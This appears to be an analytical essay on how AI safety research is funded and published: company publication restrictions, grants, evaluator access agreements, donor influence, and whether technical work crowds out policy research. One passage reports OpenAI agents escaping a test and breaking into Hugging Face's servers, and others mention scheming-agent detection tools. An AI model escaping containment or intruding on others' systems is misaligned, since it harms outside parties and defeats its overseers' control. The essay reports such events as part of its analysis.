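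The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Interpretability made up 35% of the six-year total. Another 19% covered red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% covered alignment training. There were 21 papers on policy and governance, about 1% of the total, and 13 on auditing and outside evaluation. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on evidence from systems in use.

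Silva does not separate company papers from the rest, so these figures are not a direct test of the predictions about companies. They do suggest that researchers outside companies also concentrate on models. But some authors work for companies, and others may choose topics that would help them get a job at one, so the whole field is not a clean comparison group.

Silva's narrow definition of safety also accounts for part of the result. It is drawn from companies' own safety frameworks and research agendas, and it classes most work on discrimination, privacy and accountability as ethics. Silva found 4,226 ethics papers, including 140 on regulation and standards and 111 on ways of auditing AI systems. Nearly 5% of the ethics papers used evidence from deployed systems, about six times the share among safety papers. The count also leaves out law journals and think tanks, where policy researchers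 often publish.

The topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect were rare across the field. There were 3 papers on model organisms, 19 on multi-agent safety, and 37 on agent foundations, a theoretical part of safety by design. But there were also only 2 on control, which companies now give more attention. One reason may be that companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites. Another is that each paper could have only one main topic. If researchers build a deceptive model and then examine it with interpretability tools, their paper may well count as interpretability.

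Silva used a language model to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts. When a second model disagreed, a human author decided which was right, and chose the first model in 73% of these cases. That is good enough to trust the large differences between topics, but differences of a few papers mean little.

### What companies don't publish

Companies publish only some of their research. Delaney and colleagues mention that publishing could help foreign governments, as well as competitors or attackers, and that some researchers may not want to spend time writing up their results. They think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, so companies probably do more of it than the ten papers suggest.

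In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement to get several approvals.

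The most serious allegation was that DeepMind withheld unfavourable results. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said the company held back work in which Google's models performed worse. They said it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as an attempt to make Google look good. DeepMind said it still shared hundreds of papers a year, according to the investment site TipRanks. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would embarrass it. All four articles rely on the same newspaper report, so they don't corroborate one another.

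Holding back bad results can mislead readers even when a company publishes plenty of papers on a topic. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests, its model does badly on four, and it publishes papers on only the other six. A reader counting papers would find six on safety evaluations and might conclude the company was unusually open about testing.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. Stricter rules at one company can't explain the whole decline, because Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less. Google had also given DeepMind responsibility for the Gemini chatbot, so DeepMind's researchers may have had less time for work unrelated to products.

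Companies also became less transparent about the large models behind many AI products in 2025, after improving the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's AI institute. The report found that the most capable systems were among the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withheld their training code and the size of their models and datasets. Without these details, outside safety researchers may be unable to repeat a company's experiments.

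A reorganisation at Google may affect what it publishes in future. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that the company would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation. The team assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The move would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models.

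## Can researchers paid by AI companies stay independent?

A company can reassign its own safety staff or hold back their papers. It can't do this to a university group or a non-profit, but it can decide whether to give them money, computing power or access to its models. How much influence that gives the company depends on who picks the projects and whether the company can block publication of a finding.

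### Grants to outside researchers

The main channels for outside technical work differ widely on both points.

| Channel | Sum | Who picks the projects | What the funder can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, a pool from four developers and several philanthropists | $10–12 million | The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum | Future grants |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Britain's AI Security Institute, with expert reviewers | Future contributions |
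| OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme | Over $130 million across four areas | The foundation, under an OpenAI co-founder | Future grants |
| Outside assessments at OpenAI | Access to models, records and staff | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor | Some interviews, evidence and publications |
| Share gifts by Anthropic staff, with a company match | Perhaps $76 billion, for all causes | Individual employees | Future gifts |

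Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support independent research. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until announcing its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, all officials of member companies. They include people who represent their companies to governments, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs.

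The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the second group was chosen from over 100 proposals through a "rigorous review process", but doesn't name the reviewers. It mentions no company veto over findings, though a funder may not need one if it chooses the topics. This round covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

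Still, the grants seem to support some research that the companies wouldn't have done anyway. Two of the 11 projects examine how groups of AI agents interact, a topic that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* has little money left and reserves it for "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent problems.

The Alignment Project keeps its corporate donors further from decisions about which research to fund. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. It then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

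OpenAI joined after this process had begun. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that OpenAI's $7.5 million does not influence selection and only lets the fund pay for more projects that have already passed review. A gift this late can't shape the proposals, though it may make applicants more careful next time.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system meant to be safe by design. Companies publish little on that subject. OpenAI justifies the grant by arguing that today's methods may fail as AI advances, so the field needs people working on unrelated ideas. This is close to the economists' case for outside funding of basic research. Outside funding can be short-lived, however. The UK AI Security Institute planned to open another round in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar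 programme in 2026 as unlikely.

The OpenAI Foundation has much more to give. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March. In 2024 it gave away only about $7.6 million. That included $1 million for a safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to UC Berkeley for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping AI systems under control once they are much more capable than people.

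Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for all causes. Taylor chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company. Another insider, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, runs the AI Resilience programme. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, names model safety as one of its four areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and young people, but doesn't divide the $130 million between them. (OpenAI also funds some policy research through separate grants.)

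Zaremba wants the programme to support independent institutions that evaluate models. Suppose one of them finds a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, and the news lowers the company's value by 1%. The foundation would lose $1.3 billion, ten times the value of the whole batch of grants. It might still renew the evaluator's grant, since its charitable mission is to make AI benefit everyone, but the evaluator would be unwise to count on that.

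All these grants are small beside the companies' revenue. Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft together took in more than $500 billion in 2023, about 50,000 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. *Fortune* reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in the value of the entire Alignment Project in about five hours. The comparison leaves out in-house safety research, which probably costs the companies far more than these grants. Still, a grant that keeps a university group going for years is a negligible expense for the company.

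### Computing power and access

Some support comes in forms other than grants. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays researchers a stipend and covers their computing costs for several months of full-time work. Fellows get computing resources that few universities could offer, but they also have a mentor from the company and may hope for a job there. The Alignment Project offers its grantees computing power and credits for using commercial models.

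METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. If a company withdrew that access, METR could pay to use released models like any other customer, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records.

OpenAI began letting outsiders see more of this material in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will work for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions.

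Conversations with staff are more restricted. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days, for example, Apollo could publish this only if it found independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can therefore stop Apollo from publishing a damaging fact that only OpenAI employees know, though it can't suppress Apollo's overall verdict.

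Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but it is more like a contractor than an inspector, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its work to improve their models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company broke this promise, because in many cases it can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the critic Sydney Von Arx, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.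 OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo was also among the second group of grantees of the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped finance. The grant paid for tools to detect scheming AI agents and may have had no effect on Apollo's judgement, but readers of its reports should still know about it.

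Social media research offers a precedent. Meta worked with academics to study its platforms' influence on the 2020 US election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an outside observer, judged the research trustworthy in *Independence by Permission* (2023). But he advised against copying the arrangement because Meta, even without paying the academics, had too much influence over what they could study.

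### Wealth from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares could soon bring in far more than these grants. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion, based on the company's November 2026 IPO price. About half of employees also take part in a share donation scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

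UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff, and one for each given by newer staff. A long-serving employee who donates $1 million in shares can therefore direct $4 million to a cause. The article cites TechCrunch's estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion. If 1% of the combined $76 billion went to AI safety groups, they would get $760 million, about 20 times as much as the Alignment Project. Most of the money will come later, since many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

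Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The company will own the fund outright and says it will not use the shares for lobbying or political giving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

Anthropic employees may donate to groups that review the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety framework, has acknowledged that employees could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The framework says that reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. A cash gift from an employee may not break that rule, but a reviewer that needs another gift next year could lose it by displeasing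 the donor.

Donors can influence a field without telling anyone what to conclude. Suppose there are ten safety groups with ten researchers each. Five believe developers should slow down, and the other five believe better testing is enough. Employees of a developer find the case for testing more convincing, and their donations allow the five groups that favour it to double in size. Two-thirds of the researchers now work for groups that favour testing, though nobody has changed their mind or written anything dishonest.

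Transformer expects something like this, predicting that evaluators whose work feeds into Anthropic's framework could do well, while groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, will probably get little funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, already accuses the grantmaker Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is weak evidence because she is a disappointed applicant. Coefficient may think the campaign won't work, and outsiders can't easily distinguish that judgment from self-interest.

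Coefficient matters because it dominates the philanthropic funding of AI safety, as it has itself conceded in a call for more funders. It also has a connection to Anthropic. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in the company, and Cari Tuna. KSL reports that the couple moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. (Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, too.)

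Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and some may pay for research that criticises their employer. Many will give to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. An employee who has sold all their shares also has less reason to protect the company. These factors make staff less likely to act as a bloc, but they still might, because people who work together share information and friends, and may take advice from the same few grantmakers.

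Some donors to AI safety research own part of the company under study, which is rarely true of an environmentalist who pays for climate research. This weakens the defense that both are funding work they believe in, as donors always have, and that neither is corrupt. Even sincere gifts can leave the field without well-funded critics, so it needs donors whose wealth comes from outside the AI industry.

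Safety groups have different rules about donations from AI company employees. METR has one of the strictest, refusing any made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Under an earlier, looser rule, which elizabethbarnes described in an undated post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR would accept gifts from company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they came to less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes it harder for METR to compete for researchers with companies that pay extremely well. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

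Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does paid work for the companies it studies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. When choosing partners, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence, and it promises to disclose industry sponsorship. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

Epoch's list of its larger donations shows that Coefficient has given about $48 million, or 96% of the total for donations with a stated amount. Coefficient's share of Epoch's overall income would be lower, because Epoch also earns money from contracts. Even so, a group can have many corporate clients and still depend mainly on a single philanthropist.

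Transformer found that in March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from employees of frontier developers. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, accepts neither company money nor personal gifts from those employees.

### Does funding change findings?

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies with and without industry sponsors. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published the review.

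Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as unsponsored ones to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of unsponsored studies were favourable overall, about two-thirds of sponsored ones would be. For results on side effects, the estimate was 1.37, but the interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether sponsored and unsponsored studies differed.

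Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A sponsor can also compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to test drugs they expect to work. The review establishes a strong association but doesn't show how much of it the sponsors caused.

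Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for AI safety research, but researchers have measured how common the financial ties are. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla examined the industry ties of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Hiscott reports that 88% of those working on AI, and 97% of those working on its ethics, had at some point received funding from large technology companies or worked for them.

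Abdalla and Abdalla relied on public information such as CVs, and their percentages cover only the professors whose funding they could trace. The four leading universities they studied probably have closer ties to industry than most. The phrase "at some point" covers both an old internship and a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. Above all, the study did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions, and so few had no ties that a comparison group would have been hard to find.

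Hiscott also cites a 2024 study in which AI papers written only by company researchers were about 73% more likely to be highly cited than papers written only by academics. That isn't evidence of bias, since company researchers have more computing power and may do more impressive work.

The medical results may not fully apply to AI safety. Much safety research produces methods that other researchers can try for themselves, whereas a drug trial evaluates a product. Sponsorship seems more likely to matter when an evaluator has to judge whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards are good enough, because those judgements can easily be too optimistic and outsiders often can't repeat the tests.

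Researchers could directly study whether company money affects evaluators' conclusions. They could collect reports on the same model from evaluators with and without company money, remove the names, and ask readers to rate how serious a risk each report describes. They would have to allow for differences in access, because an evaluator on good terms with a company may have seen more. A fund could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning company money or public money to its approved projects. If the projects with company money later reached milder conclusions, the choice of projects could not be the reason.

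### Research inside the companies

Employees' independence is more at risk than grantees'. A company can block its employees' papers or fire them, and many employees own its shares. A researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if an alarming paper cut the share price by 10%.

While the restrictions at Google DeepMind concerned papers about its models, a dispute at OpenAI concerned economic research. *WIRED* reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had left in September after describing, in a parting message to colleagues, a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. METR now lists Cunningham among its technical staff.

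Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. That is a reasonable aim for a company whose products cause some of the problems. But if a company publishes bad news only once it has a solution, the public will hear least about the problems nobody can solve yet.

A year later, the dispute was about talking to outsiders. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records, and METR published a detailed report in August. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment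 to safety* (2026).

One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes another, Mikita Balesni, who believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation had found more than their public letter described.

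Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence. Either way, the firings could lead other employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong to tell evaluators as little as possible, for safety. OpenAI could reduce this risk without discussing individuals by publishing rules on what employees may share with approved assessors.

Resignations are harder to interpret. Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and later joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Coxon objected to the company's continued development of advanced AI, not to censorship. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. The company says it remains true to its founding vision. Public departures show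 that some researchers will speak out even when it hurts them, but reveal little about those who disagree and stay.

### Comparing the safeguards

Four safeguards could help company-funded researchers stay independent. One is blind pooling, in which several companies pay into a fund, researchers don't know whose money they receive, and no company knows which projects it paid for. A company then can't reward a friendly researcher or punish a critical one. The AI Safety Fund pools money but isn't blind, because it publishes the names of its donors and grantees.

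Pooling also doesn't remove interests that all the companies share. Developers that controlled a blind pool would still turn down the audit method from the earlier example, because it made a costly law more likely.

Letting outsiders choose the projects deals with that problem, provided that they don't depend on the companies for their jobs or budgets. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980, with about half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. Industry groups had attacked two studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths, but in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of the data that largely confirmed the findings. One case doesn't prove that the model always works, but it shows that an institute partly funded by an industry can publish a result that could cost that industry a great deal of money.

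The Alignment Project comes closest to this model because a government institute chooses the projects and companies provide only part of the money. But it can't make the companies contribute every year. A compulsory levy would make the funding more reliable because companies couldn't choose to withdraw it.

To protect findings, the contract should let researchers publish without the funder's approval and allow only a short delay, for instance to fix a security flaw. Someone other than the company should decide whether a redaction is justified. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides some of this protection by ruling out redactions made just to hide bad results. But a right to publish is of little use if researchers can't get the data.

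Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and probably the weakest, but it helps readers weigh a study. In January 2025, Epoch apologised for not telling contributors sooner that OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI. Some of them might have refused to write problems had they known.

But people don't always make good use of a disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not correct for it enough. A footnote naming the sponsor of a safety evaluation could fail in the same way, because readers can't tell how much to discount the result unless somebody else can repeat the test.

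## Does work on controlling products crowd out policy research?

Research on controlling products crowds out policy research if people would do more policy research without it. An imbalance between the two doesn't prove this. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending on technical safety research grows from $10 million to $60 million while spending on policy research grows from $5 million to $10 million. Policy research's share of spending falls from a third to a seventh, even though its funding doubles. Technical research has crowded it out only if it would otherwise have received more than $10 million.

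The small share of policy papers at companies and AI conferences is therefore a reason to investigate crowding out, but does not establish it. Technical work could displace policy research in four ways, and the evidence for each depends on what would have happened without the technical work.

| What technical work might take or change | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| Money | Funders would have given some of the same money to policy researchers |
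| People | Some technical researchers would have gone into policy |
| Policymakers' attention | Officials would have spent more time on rules and institutions |
| The definition of the problem | Researchers and funders would have considered more kinds of harm and more kinds of remedy |

### Money

OpenAI has funded both kinds of research outside the company. In August 2026 it announced grants for 14 policy projects, chosen from more than 400 applications by people and organisations (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, which is 7.5 times the cash for the policy projects, or 3.75 times their total funding if they use all their credits.

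The policy grants are also individually small, averaging about $71,000 in cash for six months of work. OpenAI says Alignment Project grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

OpenAI has not announced a fixed sum for outside research, which would make every dollar for alignment a dollar less for policy. If it had not given the $7.5 million to alignment, it could easily have spent the money on computing power. It announced the policy grants under the heading "Global Affairs", so the two kinds of grant may come from different budgets.

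The comparison also leaves out most of what OpenAI and its foundation give away. By November the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of the grants in its AI Resilience programme, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the grantmaking platform Manifund. If even 5% of the programme's $130 million went to policy research, the gap would disappear.

Anthropic's spending on outside research points the other way. Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Futures Program to support research on AI's economic effects and proposals for dealing with them. At first it offered academics $10,000 to $50,000 each, plus $5,000 in credits, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A year later the programme had a $200 million research fund, according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic Economic Futures Research Fund Agenda July 2026* (2026). (This is presumably the same $200 million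 that Anthropic has promised from its Public Benefit Fund.)

According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, most projects should cost $5 million to $30 million, and the fund won't directly support projects below $1 million. That minimum equals the total cash in OpenAI's policy round.

Philanthropists have also increased their support for policy. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset that one person compiled from public records, shows governance grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance got about 43% of the combined total. The growth was not steady, because in 2019 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University.

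The sums have since grown. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, was worth $160 million. Coefficient gives no matching total for policy research, whose share may well have fallen.

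However, Coefficient says that its main constraint is staff time, not money, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It still turns down some good proposals to focus on its top priorities, so a large technical grant could displace a policy grant by using up grantmakers' time. It limits this risk by giving most subjects their own team, and it recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

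Coefficient gave one think tank a policy grant of $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. That is more than 11 times the cash in OpenAI's whole policy round.

Corporate money for technical work may help policy research, because a philanthropist who cares about both can spend more on policy if companies pay for alignment. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that in 2025 its AI team supported underfunded areas such as US policy advocacy.

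Philanthropists can't fill every funding gap. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a December 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several that Open Philanthropy had left unfilled. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. Neither problem was caused by alignment funding, so cutting that funding wouldn't solve them.

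Technical work therefore probably takes little money from policy research now. That could change if philanthropic money became scarce again, because funders would then have to choose between the two.

### People

In AI safety, people are scarcer than money. By a rough estimate, 300 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. In 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. The non-technical share rose from 25% to 45% while the number of people in technical work doubled.

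These estimates rest partly on guesswork from staff lists and LinkedIn profiles, and the method changed between the two years. They probably also miss many company employees who spend only some of their time on safety. Even so, they would be hard to reconcile with a mass departure from policy to technical work. They can't show whether policy work would have grown faster still if fewer people had found technical jobs.

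The risk of crowding out is greatest among people who could do either kind of work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes a field that uses technical analysis and tools to support AI governance. Its open problems include checking what data a developer used to train a model, confirming where advanced chips are, and making audits verifiable. The paper directs readers to problems that suit their background, such as machine learning, cryptography or hardware engineering.

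Frontier developers want to hire many of the specialists that policy research needs. A cryptographer who works on audits, for example, might leave to protect a company's models, and she would be hard to replace. But a lawyer who drafts licensing rules is unlikely to leave for a job in interpretability.

Philanthropists may add to the pressure. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent, and it recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. A policy institute that needs a machine learning expert must then outbid well-funded charities as well as companies.

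But some technical organisations create policy jobs. FAR.AI, a non-profit safety laboratory, will use part of its new funding to start a technical governance team that works with governments and think tanks, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. It also plans to use the funding to expand its technical team from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, shifted from technical research to communications and policy.

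The institute's change of course shows that an organisation can move from one field to the other, which makes it more plausible that some people now doing technical research would otherwise work on policy. Technical research therefore seems likely to draw specialists in technical governance away from policy work, but unlikely to draw away lawyers and political scientists. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

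### Policymakers' attention

Legislators have limited time for AI, which they can spend on technical fixes or on institutions. A legislator who expects engineers to solve a problem soon also has less reason to set up a regulator.

Watermarking hides a signal in AI-generated content that software can detect. Reuel and colleagues note that this technical remedy became popular with policymakers in several countries even though it was unclear whether existing methods would achieve the policymakers' goals or keep working as AI improved. This doesn't show that watermarking displaced other work, because nobody knows what those officials would have worked on instead.

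Technical research can also help officials make rules. Reuel and colleagues describe three ways. Researchers who track progress in video generation can warn legislators that convincing deepfakes are coming. Those who model risks can help legislators choose between remedies, such as requiring developers to register or to disclose information. Reliable ways to test a model without seeing its internal workings make it easier for third-party auditors to enforce a safety requirement.

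Such help can be cheap. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, gave $63,000 to a group that had built a common format for AI test results. The American government's AI testing institute has adopted the format. Founders Pledge argues that the ability to test models is worthless if governments dismantle the institutions that use the results, so it also funds work to support those institutions.

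This defence doesn't cover all safety research. Reuel and colleagues exclude work meant to make AI systems safer, except where it supports governance. For example, if Anthropic trains Claude to follow instructions more reliably, auditors gain no new tool. Reuel and colleagues also warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, which are often about values, and say that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance.

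Governments have acted on AI during the boom in technical research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 82 events other than funding from 2024 to mid-2026, and 26 of them concern governance, more than any other subject. These include summits and new laws. The compiler searched recent years more thoroughly, so the counts are weak evidence of growth. But they show that technical research hasn't stopped officials from acting, though they might have acted sooner or more strictly without it.

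The case for this kind of displacement is the weakest of the four. Researchers could look for it by offering technical briefings to a random half of the legislators who want one, then comparing the bills the two groups propose and the questions they ask over the next year. Briefed legislators might propose fewer rules because they had learned that some were unworkable, so someone would also have to judge the quality of the proposals.

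### Which problems count

A company can influence policy research by choosing the research questions. We can learn more about OpenAI's priorities from the subjects of its 14 policy grants than from the size of the grants.

| Subject | Projects | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, benefits, taxes and ownership | 6 | American Enterprise Institute, Centre for European Policy Studies, European Centre for International Political Economy, Progressive Policy Institute, Tax Foundation, Windfall Trust |
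| Related economic questions | 2 | Abundance Institute (energy), Nanyang Technological University (simulating how households respond to government payments) |
| Matters that touch on oversight of developers | 3 | Institute for Security and Technology, Nuclear Threat Initiative, Council on Strategic Risks |
| Uses of AI in mathematics, hospitals and parliament | 3 | Brazil's Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada, the University of São Paulo's teaching hospital, Yonsei University |

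Six projects are clearly about economic policy, or eight on a broader definition. At most three deal with oversight of developers. The project closest to oversight is from the Institute for Security and Technology, which will develop ways to detect AI systems that are improving themselves uncontrollably, a shared scheme for classifying incidents, and rules for when a warning sign calls for a coordinated response from companies and governments.

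The Nuclear Threat Initiative will study how countries could legally share information about AI's biological risks. The Council on Strategic Risks will train national-security professionals and publish analysis on oversight and human control. Yonsei will study how South Korea's parliament oversees the government. None of the 14 projects is about how to audit a developer, license its models or hold it liable.

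Some of the subjects suit OpenAI. The European Centre for International Political Economy will develop a framework for a "Right to AI", which includes wider access to the kind of product OpenAI sells. The Abundance Institute, which Transformer describes as overtly industry-friendly, will compare ways American states can generate and transmit more power for data centres.

Other projects could produce answers unwelcome to OpenAI. The Tax Foundation will examine how governments should raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits, and it might recommend higher taxes on companies such as OpenAI. OpenAI says it wants grantees to challenge its assumptions. The grantees' results are due in 2027.

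OpenAI may not have deliberately avoided funding work on oversight. It offered the grants to develop ideas in its own April 2026 paper on industrial policy, so many of the applicants were probably economists. If OpenAI published the subjects of the rejected proposals, outsiders could see whether it had turned down work on oversight or few people had proposed any.

Anthropic's programme raises a similar question. It studies AI's economic impact, an unflattering subject for an AI company. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* reports the launch alongside a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The prediction had upset the Trump administration.

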